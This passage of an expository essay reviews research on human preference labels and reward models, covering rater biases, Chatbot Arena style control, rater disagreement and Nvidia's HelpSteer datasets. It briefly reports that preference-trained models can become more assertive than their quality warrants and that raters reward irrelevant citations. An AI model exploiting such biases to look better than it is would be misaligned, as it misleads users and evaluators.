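If the two differences are also unrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1 across pairs, responsiveness contributes 4 of the 5 units of variance in the total. Its correlation with the total is then √(4/5), or 0.89, and that of general quality is √(1/5), or 0.45.

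Now suppose the chatbot improves until nearly all its answers do what the user asked, so that the standard deviation of the difference in responsiveness falls to 0.25. Responsiveness now contributes 0.25 units of variance, while general quality still contributes 1. The two correlations swap, to 0.45 for responsiveness and 0.89 for general quality. The raters' standards have not changed, but an analyst who looked at their choices would probably conclude that they now cared mostly about style.

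The analyst's problem also arises when training a reward model. In ordinary regression, the uncertainty about a factor's weight grows as the factor's spread shrinks, so with a quarter of the spread it takes about sixteen times as many examples to estimate the weight equally well. Roughly the same is true of the Bradley–Terry fit. In the extreme case, both answers in every pair do everything the user asked, so responsiveness adds nothing to the reward gap and the labels contain no information about how much raters care about it. A model that scored only the part of the reward that doesn't depend on the prompt could then fit the labels as well as any other.

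This is arguably harmless as long as the prompts stay as easy as the ones in the dataset. If a chatbot nearly always does what users ask, its answers differ mainly in quality, and the developer should want labels about that. On harder prompts, answers will more often fail to do what the user asked, and the reward model will have to trade responsiveness off against polish with very little evidence about how people weigh the two.

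Separate scores would make this problem visible but would not automatically solve it, since two fully responsive answers would both get top marks for responsiveness and the gap would still be zero. A preference label looks the same whether both answers deserve 5 out of 5 for responsiveness or both deserve 2, while separate scores would show the difference. A developer who found that nearly every answer had a 5 would know to collect pairs in which one answer misses something. Datasets with attribute ratings for chatbot answers allow this kind of check.

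A developer could also make the opposite mistake and fill a dataset with answers to the wrong question. Responsiveness would then decide almost every choice, and the labels would contain little information about prose. So a finding that raters care mostly about one quality is hard to interpret without knowing how much the answers differed in both responsiveness and prose.

### Reasons behind a side-by-side choice

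Search companies also collect overall preferences. Google describes a test in which raters compare results from the current system with results from a proposed change, and evaluate whether the pages are a helpful match for the query. Rijo reports that Google ran 124,942 of these experiments in 2023. Like a choice between two chatbot answers, a choice between two lists of results combines different reasons into one judgment.

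*Relevance Dimensions in Preference-based IR Evaluation* (Kim, Kazai and Zitouni, 2013) examined why judges prefer one list of search results to another. Judges said which of two lists they preferred overall and on each of several dimensions. Their overall choice combined several dimensions and went well beyond topicality. Scores computed from grades of single documents matched the judges' preferences on topicality, but matched their overall preferences less well, largely because judges also valued a diverse list, and a grade for a single page can't capture diversity. Asking about each dimension also improved the quality of the judgments. This is encouraging for anyone considering two scores, since the extra question might only have tired people.

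The strength of a preference also matters, because a dataset that records only the winner makes a slight preference look the same as a strong one. Golbus and colleagues had five assessors compare the result pages of two search engines for each query and took the most common answer. The assessors preferred one side on about 91% of queries, but had more than a slight preference on only 23%. Most of the choices were therefore close, and in close pairs a minor difference can decide the winner.

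Raters may also weigh writing quality differently when they compare pages. Golbus and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a badly written page that answers a user's specific question. Judges might grade it fairly high when they see it alone, but far lower after reading a page that is better written and more on topic. The study didn't measure the effect of prose separately. Overall, about 75% of grades stayed the same when the judge had read another page first, about 22% moved by one step and about 3% moved by more. Some grades would have changed anyway, because people don't always grade the same page the same way twice, and the researchers left the comparison with that ordinary inconsistency for future work. If the effect is real, it applies to preference labels, since the raters who produce them always see two answers together.

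### A test of whether the qualities are distinct

None of these studies chose its aspects by testing whether raters distinguish them. *Relevance Judgment* (Xu and Chen, 2006) approached that question with methods from psychological testing. Xu and Chen started from the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation, in which a cooperative speaker is truthful, relevant and clear, and gives as much information as the listener needs. From this they derived five factors that might make a document relevant: topicality, novelty, reliability, understandability and scope.

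In psychological testing, researchers ask several differently worded questions about each factor. If people see two factors as distinct, their answers to questions about the same factor should correlate more strongly than their answers to questions about different factors. This is a more demanding check than asking one question per factor, because a single question about clarity can't separate an opinion about clarity from a general liking for the page.

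Xu and Chen found that topicality and novelty mattered most. Reliability and understandability also mattered, but scope had no significant effect. The range problem applies here as well. People may not care about scope, or the documents in the survey may have differed too little in scope to show an effect.

Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *Multidimensional Relevance Modeling via Psychometrics and Crowdsourcing*, re-examined the procedure, corrected for several weaknesses that could put its findings in doubt, and ran it on a larger scale with online workers and stricter checks on their answers. The ranking of the five factors is therefore less secure than the method itself. Before committing to two scores, a developer could use the same method on chatbot answers, asking raters a few questions about responsiveness and a few about general quality to see whether their ratings separate into those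 two groups. The novelty factor would need some adapting, since chatbot users have usually read the earlier turns and seldom want them repeated.

### Tencent's five labels

*LARF* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of a relevance model for Yuanbao, an AI search application from the Chinese company Tencent. The training data consists of about 300,000 examples that people labelled on a scale from 0 to 5. Each example has separate labels for semantic relevance, source authority, content quality and timeliness, and a fifth label for overall relevance.

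No fixed formula turns the four labels into the fifth. Tang and colleagues reason that the importance of each quality depends on the query and the document. A search for today's exchange rate, for example, needs a fresh page more than a search for a poem does. The model has to learn from the overall labels how much each quality matters. During later reinforcement learning, it earns credit for each label separately. Before weighting, it gets full credit for the exact grade, 37% for a grade one step away and 14% for a grade two steps away.

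Tang and colleagues' division differs from Google's in ways that matter for the two-score question. Their prompt for evaluating search results contains the query and asks for all four qualities together, so the query can influence the grade for content quality. Their definition of content quality also includes completeness, so a page can lose marks for quality because it fails to answer the query. Timeliness also depends on the query, because it means fitting the period that the query implies. Of the four qualities, source authority looks the least dependent on the request.

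Tang and colleagues compared a model that predicts only overall relevance with one that predicts all five labels, using the same training examples. The share of exactly correct overall grades rose from 50.65% to 50.98%, or about 53 more correct answers on a test set of about 16,000 examples. The sampling error of either percentage is about 0.4 points, so the gain could easily be chance. The model improved more clearly on the coarser task of telling relevant pages from irrelevant ones, where its F1 score rose from 78.61 to 80.22. F1 balances the share of relevant pages that the model finds against the share of its selections that are relevant. Exact accuracy rose far more, by about two points, when Tang and colleagues added a training term that widens the margin between the correct overall grade and the closest competing grade.

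They also tested a small version of the finished model on Yuanbao users. The rate of highly satisfactory results rose by 1.77% and the rate of unsatisfactory ones fell by 3.22%. The test compared the whole new system with the old one, so we can't tell how much the extra labels contributed.

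## Single preference votes on chatbot answers

Unlike the search studies that collected several grades for each page, most preference datasets record only which answer won. The reasons behind the votes have to be inferred, usually from statistics on many votes and occasionally from experiments that change the answers.

A vote can reflect only what the rater noticed. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text of 1,000 prompts and pairs of answers, so that raters had to move the mouse over the words to read them. Three people judged each pair. Raters returned to the prompt in 26% of cases and to the answer they chose in 38%. They often skipped the ends of answers, especially of the one they rejected. Reading with a mouse is slow, which may discourage rereading. Still, a rater who misses the words "straight from the fridge" the first time will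 probably vote without noticing them.

### Style control in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public website where people type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for one. The site ranks the chatbots with the Bradley–Terry model, giving each chatbot a strength β in place of a score for each answer. In August 2024 it added terms for length and formatting, a method it calls style control. As LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) sets it out, the model becomes

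P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄).

Each z is a difference between the two answers in length, lists, headers or bold text, and each γ is the weight that voters seem to give it. For length, the difference is (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B), which the site rescales so that the four weights are comparable. Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional, so a gap of 20 tokens (word fragments) is only 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40.

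In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues added terms for emoji and tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, using a language model to classify tone. The weights for length and formatting changed little.

| Feature | 2024, formatting terms only | 2024, formatting and length | 2025, with emoji and tone added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | not included | 0.249 | 0.238 |
| Lists | 0.111 | 0.031 | 0.020 |
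| Headers | 0.044 | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| Bold text | 0.056 | 0.019 | 0.014 |

An answer one unit longer than an otherwise equal rival wins about 56% of the time. One unit is probably a standard deviation, as is usual after this kind of rescaling. One extra unit of bold text raises the chance of winning from 50% to just over 50.3%. Adding length to the model cut the apparent effect of lists by almost three quarters, presumably because long answers contain more lists.

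Small weights can still change the rankings when many chatbots have similar scores. In the 2024 figures, controlling for length and formatting moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Chen and colleagues report similar changes for the next generation, with Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick falling and Claude 3.7 rising. *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's public release of its leaderboard code, uses the same kind of extended Bradley–Terry model for the style-controlled rankings.

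Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes similar results from a rival leaderboard with different users, who vote during their ordinary chatbot conversations. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than the other won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Controlling for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from 1st place to 4th and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 5th to 10th. Users also tended to prefer the answer that took longer to load. Scale AI suspects that they took the delay as a sign of careful thought, but acknowledges that some unmeasured difference between the answers may explain the preference.

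### Bias or benefit

A positive weight on length could mean that voters are easily impressed by long answers, or that longer answers were more useful. Each chatbot has its own β, which captures most of its average quality, so the length weight comes mainly from votes where one chatbot wrote more than it usually does. It may have written more because the question needed it. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning problem, where an answer that works through the steps is both longer and more likely to be right. The length weight therefore includes some of the effect that the reasoning had on votes.

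Some of the length effect seems to depend on the request. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, fitted the same kind of model to votes on chatbots that search the web. The weight on length was 0.334 over all prompts but only 0.156 for factual lookups, where most people presumably want little beyond the fact. This difference is easier to explain if voters want as much text as the question needs than if they have a general taste for long answers.

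Tone is a clearer example. In Chen and colleagues' data, answers in a very negative tone beat neutral ones 54% of the time and mildly negative ones 65% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them. A sarcastic answer to "Roast me" does what the user asked, but a regression with a term for tone and no information about the request treats the sarcasm as style.

Randomised trials, which LMSYS hoped to run, could show whether making an answer longer causes people to vote for it. To find out whether those voters were right, a researcher would need some outcome besides the vote, such as whether an egg cooked by following the answer had a runny yolk.

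A style-controlled score estimates how often a chatbot would win if both answers had the same length and formatting. It still reflects clear sentences, good organisation and a confident manner, along with accuracy and attention to the request, so it does not measure responsiveness either.

### Citations and confident wording

Citations are a useful test of whether voters reward substance or its appearance, because someone can check whether the cited page supports the claim. Miroyan and colleagues collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes over seven weeks in 2025. Answers with more citations tended to win, with a weight of 0.209. For about 800 of the conversations, a language model compared each claim with the page cited for it. The weight was 0.29 for citations that supported their claims and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, so voters seem to have given irrelevant citations nearly as much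 credit as supporting ones.

Voters may not have opened the links. The unsupported category also included tangential sources and claims that strayed slightly from the cited page, so not every unsupported citation was a fabrication. The finding is also a correlation. An answer that makes many claims has room for more citations of every kind, and people may like it for the claims. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect, but 800 conversations may have contained too few of them to reveal one.

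These voters did have one advantage over hired raters, because they had written the prompts and knew what they meant. Three experts judged 100 of the pairs and, excluding ties, agreed with the user's vote 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Some of the disagreement must come from carelessness, but some is probably because the experts didn't know what the user wanted.

An earlier experiment gives firmer evidence about appearances because the researchers varied the manner of the answers. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They used hidden instructions to make the models sound authoritative or cautious, among other variations. One group of crowdworkers scored the answers overall from 1 to 5, and another marked specific errors. The researchers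 also checked 300 answers themselves for each type of error to estimate the true rate.

The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, and they missed more of them in assertive answers. The researchers found fewer factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, but the crowdworkers reported more. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. Assertiveness ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality scores. That correlation alone could mean that good answers tend to be assertive, but this would not easily explain why the crowdworkers missed more errors in assertive answers.

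Hosking and colleagues separately modelled the overall scores using the ten kinds of error that raters had marked. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. Factual errors and changes to information in the request lowered it much less. Harmful content and bad grammar had no measurable effect, but fewer than 1% of the answers had either fault, so the range is again too restricted to show that people don't mind them.

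The same study includes a small test of the halo effect. Some pairs contained an answer that the model had written for a different prompt. Raters gave that answer the lower overall score more than 97% of the time, so they were paying attention, and they correctly marked it down for relevance. But they also marked it down for factual errors and for contradicting itself, although a mismatched prompt doesn't make an answer less accurate or consistent. The instructions had told them to judge facts regardless of the request. Evidently, raters can let responsiveness affect other scores even when they rate it separately. This didn't happen with every score, since they did not mark the mismatched answers down for repetition or formatting.

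Later findings about other cues, including the one on irrelevant citations in Search Arena, fit the idea that raters take shortcuts. Chen and colleagues found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and de Langis and colleagues watched raters decide before they had finished reading. Hosking and colleagues also had preliminary evidence about training that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with a large amount of human preference data, was more assertive than the other models at the same level of rated quality.

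### Why raters disagree about the same pair

Shared habits like these push votes in one direction, but raters also disagree with one another. Most preference datasets are published with only one label per pair, so readers can't see this disagreement. For *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues obtained the individual votes for two datasets: MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each, and HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 with three to five. Raters chose opposite answers in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference.

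Zhang and colleagues read 100 of these disagreements from each dataset and sorted the causes into ten categories. One disagreement can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt has more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
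| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Answering or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Factual and other errors | 14% | 24% |

The samples are small, and sorting the disagreements takes judgment. When three of the researchers independently labelled another 50 disagreements from each dataset, their agreement (kappa) was just under 0.6. But errors clearly account for a minority of the cases, so treating a dissenting vote as a mistake would usually be wrong.

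The top row covers disagreement about what the user asked for. For the prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one answer introduced itself as a database server and described its virtues, while the other displayed a command prompt for the user to type into. A rater's choice between them depends on which kind of response she thinks the user wanted. The TREC assessors who imagined different users behind one query had the same problem. In both cases, a sentence from the user explaining what they wanted would settle the disagreement.

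Zhang and colleagues classify the next four rows as response style. Clarifying the request could not settle all of these disagreements, since two readers can agree on what a bean recipe in the manner of "Jabberwocky" should be and still find different poems funny. But some disagreements about style are partly about the request. One user had overheard the term "Schrödinger's cat" and wanted to know what it meant. Raters who disagreed about how technical the explanation should be were partly disagreeing about how much this user knew. The same applies to the user who asked whether gold or silver makes a better gift and received 356 words from one chatbot and 53 from the other. The 20% and 22% in the top row therefore probably underestimate how often raters disagreed about what the user wanted.

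The ten categories also leave out disagreement over how much each quality matters. Two raters may both see that the guide to boiling eggs is better written and that it overlooks the fridge, but vote differently because they weigh these facts differently. Their votes would show only that they disagree, even though their scores would match if they rated the two qualities separately.

How raters disagree also depends on the form of the question. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 students judged the same pairs of answers twice, once by rating each answer alone and once by choosing between the two. Agreement between students was similar in both formats, with a kappa of 0.38 for preferences worked out from the ratings and 0.40 for direct choices. But a student's ratings and choices gave the same result only 60% of the time, with "no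 preference" as a possible result. Most of the pairs that split students most sharply in one format did not do so in the other. A developer who switches from votes to scores should therefore expect different disagreements, but not necessarily fewer.

### How reward models treat a split vote

If half the raters prefer each answer, a Bradley–Terry reward model should give the two nearly equal scores. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and tested them on new pairs. Models trained on MultiPref's majority labels gave the favoured answer an average predicted probability of 0.79 when raters had agreed and 0.80 when they had been divided. Models trained on every individual vote were less confident overall, but the two averages were still almost equal, at 0.67 and 0.66. On HelpSteer2, the models were slightly less confident about divided pairs.

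The size of the reward gap was thus slightly worse than guessing at finding the divided pairs. Zhang and colleagues did better with a reward model that predicts a spread of scores for each answer. Given one pair with a serious disagreement and one without, it picked out the divided pair 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2, and it predicted individual preferences as accurately as an ordinary reward model. A wide spread suggests that people will disagree about an answer, but it doesn't show whether they will disagree about the request or about the prose.

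Language models used as judges were similarly decisive. On MultiPref, one such judge picked a winner in 74% of the pairs on which raters disagreed and 73% of the pairs on which they agreed. For prompts that left out necessary information, a judge gave an average score of 8.5 out of 10 to answers that covered several readings and 6.9 to answers that asked the user what they meant. Training on scores like these would discourage a chatbot from asking users to clarify their requests.

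### What one score makes of mixed criteria

The rater's criterion affects the vote, but the reward model never receives it as input. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call any such factor hidden context. It includes who the rater is, what instructions she had and what she happened to notice. They prove that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to such votes ranks answers by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory that equals an answer's average chance of beating the other answers. The proof assumes plenty of votes, pairs drawn evenly from all the answers, and a model flexible enough to give each answer any score.

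The reason is visible in the condition for the best fit. When no change in the scores can reduce the loss, every answer a satisfies

Σ_b σ(r_a − r_b) = Σ_b p(a, b),

where the sums run over the other answers b, and p(a, b) is the share of voters who prefer a to b. The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for a, and it rises with a's score. So an answer with more actual wins must have a higher score. How much anybody gained from a win appears nowhere in the equation.

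Suppose half the raters judge only whether an answer does what the user asked, and half judge only the writing. They compare three answers to the question about boiling an egg from the fridge: the plain six-minute answer, the guide with times for room-temperature eggs, and a slightly less polished guide that covers only hard-boiled eggs. Each rater privately scores each answer from 0 to 10 and always votes for the one she scores higher.

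| Answer | Value to raters who judge responsiveness | Value to raters who judge writing | Average value | Average chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-minute answer | 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 50% |
| Room-temperature guide | 2 | 7 | 4.5 | 75% |
| Hard-boiled guide | 1 | 6 | 3.5 | 25% |

The six-minute answer has by far the highest average value, but raters split evenly between it and each guide. They always prefer the room-temperature guide to the hard-boiled guide. The best-fitting scores are 0.76 for the room-temperature guide, 0 for the six-minute answer and −0.76 for the hard-boiled guide. With these scores, the reward model predicts that 68% of raters will prefer the room-temperature guide to the six-minute answer, when exactly half do. A policy trained on these scores would learn to write the room-temperature guide.

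If a clumsy note that says "six to eight mins ish" replaces the hard-boiled guide, the raters who care about responsiveness rank the note between the other two answers, and those who care about writing rank it last. The six-minute answer now wins 75% of its comparisons and the room-temperature guide wins 50%, so their scores change places even though no rater has changed her mind about either of them. Which group's favorite scores higher therefore depends on the other answers in the dataset. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) finds the same dependence in DPO, a popular method that trains the policy on preference labels without a separate reward model. Even unlimited data does not remove it.

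Average value isn't necessarily the right target either. It requires comparing one person's 10 with another's, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that it can let the people with the most extreme preferences determine the result. In the egg example, a developer might reasonably give no weight to raters who ignored the question, but can't do so with single votes because nothing in the data identifies those raters.

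The two rankings often agree. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that they do when hidden context acts like the same kind of random noise on every answer, as independent mistakes roughly do. The rankings disagree when hidden context favours some answers over others, as a taste for polish does. Researchers also dispute how much harm follows in practice. A 2025 proof showed that, when users differ, RLHF can fall exponentially short of the best achievable average utility. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues respond by analysing a version of RLHF that limits how large rewards can get, and they describe RLHF as "a decent utilitarian aligner".

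Siththaranjan and colleagues also studied a real mixture of criteria, Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which combines votes on which answer is more helpful with votes on which is more harmless. They trained reward models on each half and on the whole, then tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher for 52% of these prompts, the one trained on harmlessness for 4%, and the one trained on both for 25%. The harmlessness model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness, so neither half alone produced a model that judged both criteria well.

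A model that predicted a spread of scores for each answer, and judged the answer by the low end, reduced the 25% to 13% with little loss of accuracy about helpfulness. This method needs no record of which question each rater was answering. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that developers who have such a record could instead train separate models for the two criteria and choose explicitly how to combine them.

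## Datasets that rate each answer on several attributes

Some datasets record more than which answer raters preferred. Nvidia has built several of these under the name HelpSteer. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) argued in *HelpSteer* that existing preference data didn't specify what made one answer more helpful than another, so a model trained on it could learn to prefer long answers just for their length. Their raters scored each answer from 0 to 4 on five attributes.

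| Attribute | What the rater judges |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness | How useful the answer is overall |
| Correctness | Whether the facts are right and the answer covers everything the instruction required |
| Coherence | Whether the answer is clear, consistent and free of repetition |
| Complexity | How much education or expertise the language calls for |
| Verbosity | How long-winded the answer is |

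The last two describe an answer without praising it, so a 4 for verbosity is not better than a 0.

About 200 contractors in the United States rated the 37,120 answers in the first dataset, with one person per answer. The second dataset, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), used about 1,000 raters, with at least three for each of its 21,362 answers and two more when the first three disagreed widely about helpfulness. Each rater scored both answers to a prompt, one after the other, to make the two sets of scores easier to compare.

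### Which scores absorb responsiveness

None of HelpSteer2's five attributes measures responsiveness alone. Helpfulness and correctness cover most of it. Under the dataset's guidelines, an answer gets 4 for helpfulness if it is "completely aligned with the spirit of what the prompt was asking for". It gets 0 for correctness if everything in it is false or if it attempts the wrong task.

The guide to boiling eggs might get 2 for correctness because its times are wrong for an egg from the fridge. An answer that gave the right time but invented a reason why the white sets first might also get 2. A reader can't tell from the score alone whether the answer overlooked part of the request or got a fact wrong.

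Of the five attributes, coherence is the closest to general quality. In one of the guidelines' examples, a user asks for a list of ways to prevent and treat eczema, and the answer suggests that the user's soul may be tainted and needs spiritual guidance. The suggested ratings are 0 for correctness and 1 for helpfulness, but 3 for coherence. A rater who follows this example will reward an answer for being clear even when it is wrong and unhelpful.

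Verbosity scores depend partly on the request, because raters judge length against what the user would expect. Two answers of the same length can get different scores if one user asked a yes-or-no question and the other asked for an essay.

Whether an answer follows the request can also affect several scores at once. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) gives an example from HelpSteer2 in which a user asked for a limerick and only one of the answers was a limerick. That answer scored higher on several attributes because, according to the paper, it fulfilled the request.

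### Agreement and correlations

Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a gap of four points counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one. The table shows agreement at three stages of HelpSteer2 and how closely each attribute correlated with helpfulness in both datasets.

| Attribute | Agreement at first | After better instructions and checks | Final agreement | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 |
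|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 | – | – |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 | 0.853 | 0.943 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 | 0.635 | 0.498 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 | 0.236 | 0.181 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 | 0.256 | 0.060 |

The final agreement figures overstate how consistently raters judged the answers. Wang and colleagues kept only the three ratings of each answer that agreed most closely, then dropped about 10% of the samples because raters still disagreed about helpfulness. Nvidia and its contractor discarded about half of all the ratings during the project. Agreement improved partly because the instructions became clearer and partly because the project removed the people and answers that caused the disagreement.

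Agreement on coherence is low partly because few answers were incoherent; the average score was 3.64 out of 4. When nearly every answer gets a 3 or a 4, raters would often agree by chance, and kappa discounts that agreement. The low figure therefore doesn't prove that people are bad at judging coherence.

The narrow range also complicates the correlations. In HelpSteer2, coherence became a weaker predictor of helpfulness and correctness became a stronger one. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger chatbots had made nearly all the answers coherent, so helpfulness depended more on whether the facts were right. This is another example of the restriction-of-range problem. Averaging three people's scores probably also strengthened the correlation between correctness and helpfulness, since it removes some of the random error that weakens correlations.

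For the first dataset, Wang and colleagues report that the other four attributes together account for 73.0% of the variation in helpfulness. Correctness has a correlation of 0.8525 with helpfulness, so it alone accounts for 72.7% (0.8525²). Adding the other three scores to correctness therefore improves a linear prediction of helpfulness by almost nothing.

### Two readings of a high correlation

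The qualities may actually occur together. A strong chatbot tends to interpret the request correctly, get the facts right and write clearly, while a weak one tends to fail at all three. Careful raters would then give correlated scores because the qualities themselves are correlated in the answers.

Alternatively, raters may score every attribute from one overall impression. Someone who likes an answer might give it a 4 for both helpfulness and correctness without judging the two separately. The correlation would then be mostly a halo effect, and five scores would contain little more information than one.

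In HelpSteer2, raters' opinions on helpfulness and correctness may move together. The final filter was based only on disagreements about helpfulness, yet it raised agreement on correctness by 0.078, almost as much as the 0.085 rise for helpfulness. Agreement on complexity and verbosity rose by only about 0.01. So where raters disagreed about an answer's helpfulness, they usually disagreed about its correctness too.

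This still doesn't prove a halo effect, because helpfulness is an overall score that should take correctness into account. A rater who misses a factual error will score both too high, even if she judges each separately. Comparing correctness with coherence would be a fairer test, since a clear answer can be wrong.

One way to run that test is to compare scores across raters. Suppose one person's correctness and coherence scores have a correlation of 0.5. If her correctness scores correlate almost as well with another person's coherence scores for the same answers, the two qualities probably do occur together. If the correlation falls to 0.1, a much larger drop than ordinary disagreement about coherence would explain, personal impressions probably account for most of the original correlation. HelpSteer2 suits this comparison because several people scored every answer on every attribute.

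Comparing raters would not reveal a halo effect that they all share. If a neat table makes everyone more generous about correctness, one person's correctness scores will still match another's coherence scores. To detect this, a researcher would have to edit the answers, for example by making the prose of the six-minute answer clumsy without changing its content. Any fall in its correctness score would be a halo effect. Hosking and colleagues' mismatched answers were a test of this kind, and raters marked them down for factual errors they didn't contain.

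The HelpSteer2 raters did not just copy one overall opinion into every evaluative score. If they had, coherence would have correlated with helpfulness more strongly than 0.5, even given coherence's narrow range. Golbus and colleagues' search judges also separated a page's fit with the query from its quality to some extent. The more serious doubt is about helpfulness and correctness, the two scores that reflect most of an answer's responsiveness.

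### Ratings and preferences for the same answers

If five scores mostly repeat one another, a developer could ask for just one. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for this view. Raters scored each answer in HelpSteer2 on the five attributes, then chose the better of the two answers and marked it as slightly better, better or much better. They explained their choices in writing and couldn't declare a tie, though they could reject both answers as invalid.

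Wang and colleagues had 7,118 preferences left after removing the pairs on which raters disagreed most and those that averaged to a tie. The strength of these preferences correlated strongly (0.90) with the difference in helpfulness scores. But when two answers had the same helpfulness score, raters still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases. A direct comparison can evidently reveal differences too small to show up on a five-point scale.

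The guidelines also told raters to prioritize following instructions, then correctness, formatting and clarity. A rater who followed them would choose the six-minute answer over the guide, even if she liked the guide's tables. Raters were supposed to choose "slightly better" only when the answers were equally correct and followed instructions equally well, so the strength of a preference can help show the reason for it. It doesn't always identify the reason, because "much better" could also mean a large difference in readability.

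A language model labeled 37% of the raters' written explanations as discussing relevance to the prompt and 38% as discussing good writing. Raters evidently considered both, though a rater can mention a quality that didn't decide the choice.

Wang and colleagues used the data to compare Bradley–Terry training on the preferences with regression, which trains the reward model to predict the ratings by reducing the squared difference between its prediction and the rater's score. They also tried a "scaled" Bradley–Terry loss, which multiplies the usual loss by 1, 2 or 3 according to the strength of the preference. They tested the models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer.

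| Reward model | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Regression on all five attributes | 92.4% |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0% |
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry | 91.5% |
| Scaled Bradley–Terry | 92.7% |
| Scaled Bradley–Terry, starting from the helpfulness-only regression model | 93.7% |
| The same, with a final adjustment that extrapolates from the first stage to the second | 94.1% |

The best regression model and the best Bradley–Terry model trained from scratch were about equally accurate, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the data's format doesn't matter much as long as training uses all the information in it. Combining the formats helped, but when they replaced the preferences in the second stage with differences in helpfulness ratings, accuracy was only 92.9%, so the preferences seem to have added information the ratings lacked.

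### The case for one overall judgment

The model that predicted only helpfulness scored 0.6 points higher on RewardBench than the one that predicted all five attributes. That difference could easily be chance on a test of this size. But the five-attribute model failed to come out ahead even though Wang and colleagues had searched for the weights for combining its scores that did best on RewardBench itself.

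One score is also simpler to use. There are no separate objectives that might conflict, and nobody has to decide how much each is worth. That decision can be awkward. To choose training examples with an earlier reward model, Wang and colleagues used

0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence,

with weights that they chose because they worked well on RewardBench. Suppose the egg guide loses two points for helpfulness and two for correctness because it overlooks the fridge. Its total falls by 2.9. A false claim that cost it the same points would lower the total by exactly as much. No choice of weights could make the reward model stricter about overlooked requests without also making it stricter about facts, because the two faults lower the same scores.

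This experiment is limited evidence for a single score because it compared one overall score with five attributes that don't isolate responsiveness. It can't show how a separate responsiveness score would have performed. The helpfulness ratings also came from people who had to consider the other attributes. Even with those other scores left out of the training data, asking for them may have improved the helpfulness ratings, since Kim, Kazai and Zitouni's search study suggests that asking about individual qualities can improve judgments.

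The original HelpSteer, however, offers some evidence for scoring attributes separately. It used SteerLM, which trains a chatbot on answers labelled with attribute scores so that it can write new answers to match the scores a developer requests. The chatbot trained with all five attributes scored 7.54 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test that uses GPT-4 as the judge. Removing any one attribute lowered the score to between 6.92 and 7.17. But MT-Bench has only 80 two-part questions, and SteerLM uses the scores as instructions to the chatbot, where they may be more useful than in a reward model.

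A reward model that scores verbosity separately can also learn to recognize long answers without treating length as a sign of quality. A developer can then give verbosity a negative weight, as Nvidia did for some of its tests.

Raters' written explanations were less useful than their scores or preferences. Wang and colleagues trained a model to write a rater's justification before naming the better answer, and it reached 88.1% on RewardBench. The same kind of model reached 90.0% when trained only to name the better answer. They caution that the dataset was small and the explanations had no fixed form, so a more structured record of raters' reasons might do better.

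### HelpSteer3 and overall preferences

Nvidia's next dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), relied on overall preferences. It contains 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 raters. Each label records which answer was preferred and how strongly, and raters justified their choices in a sentence or two.

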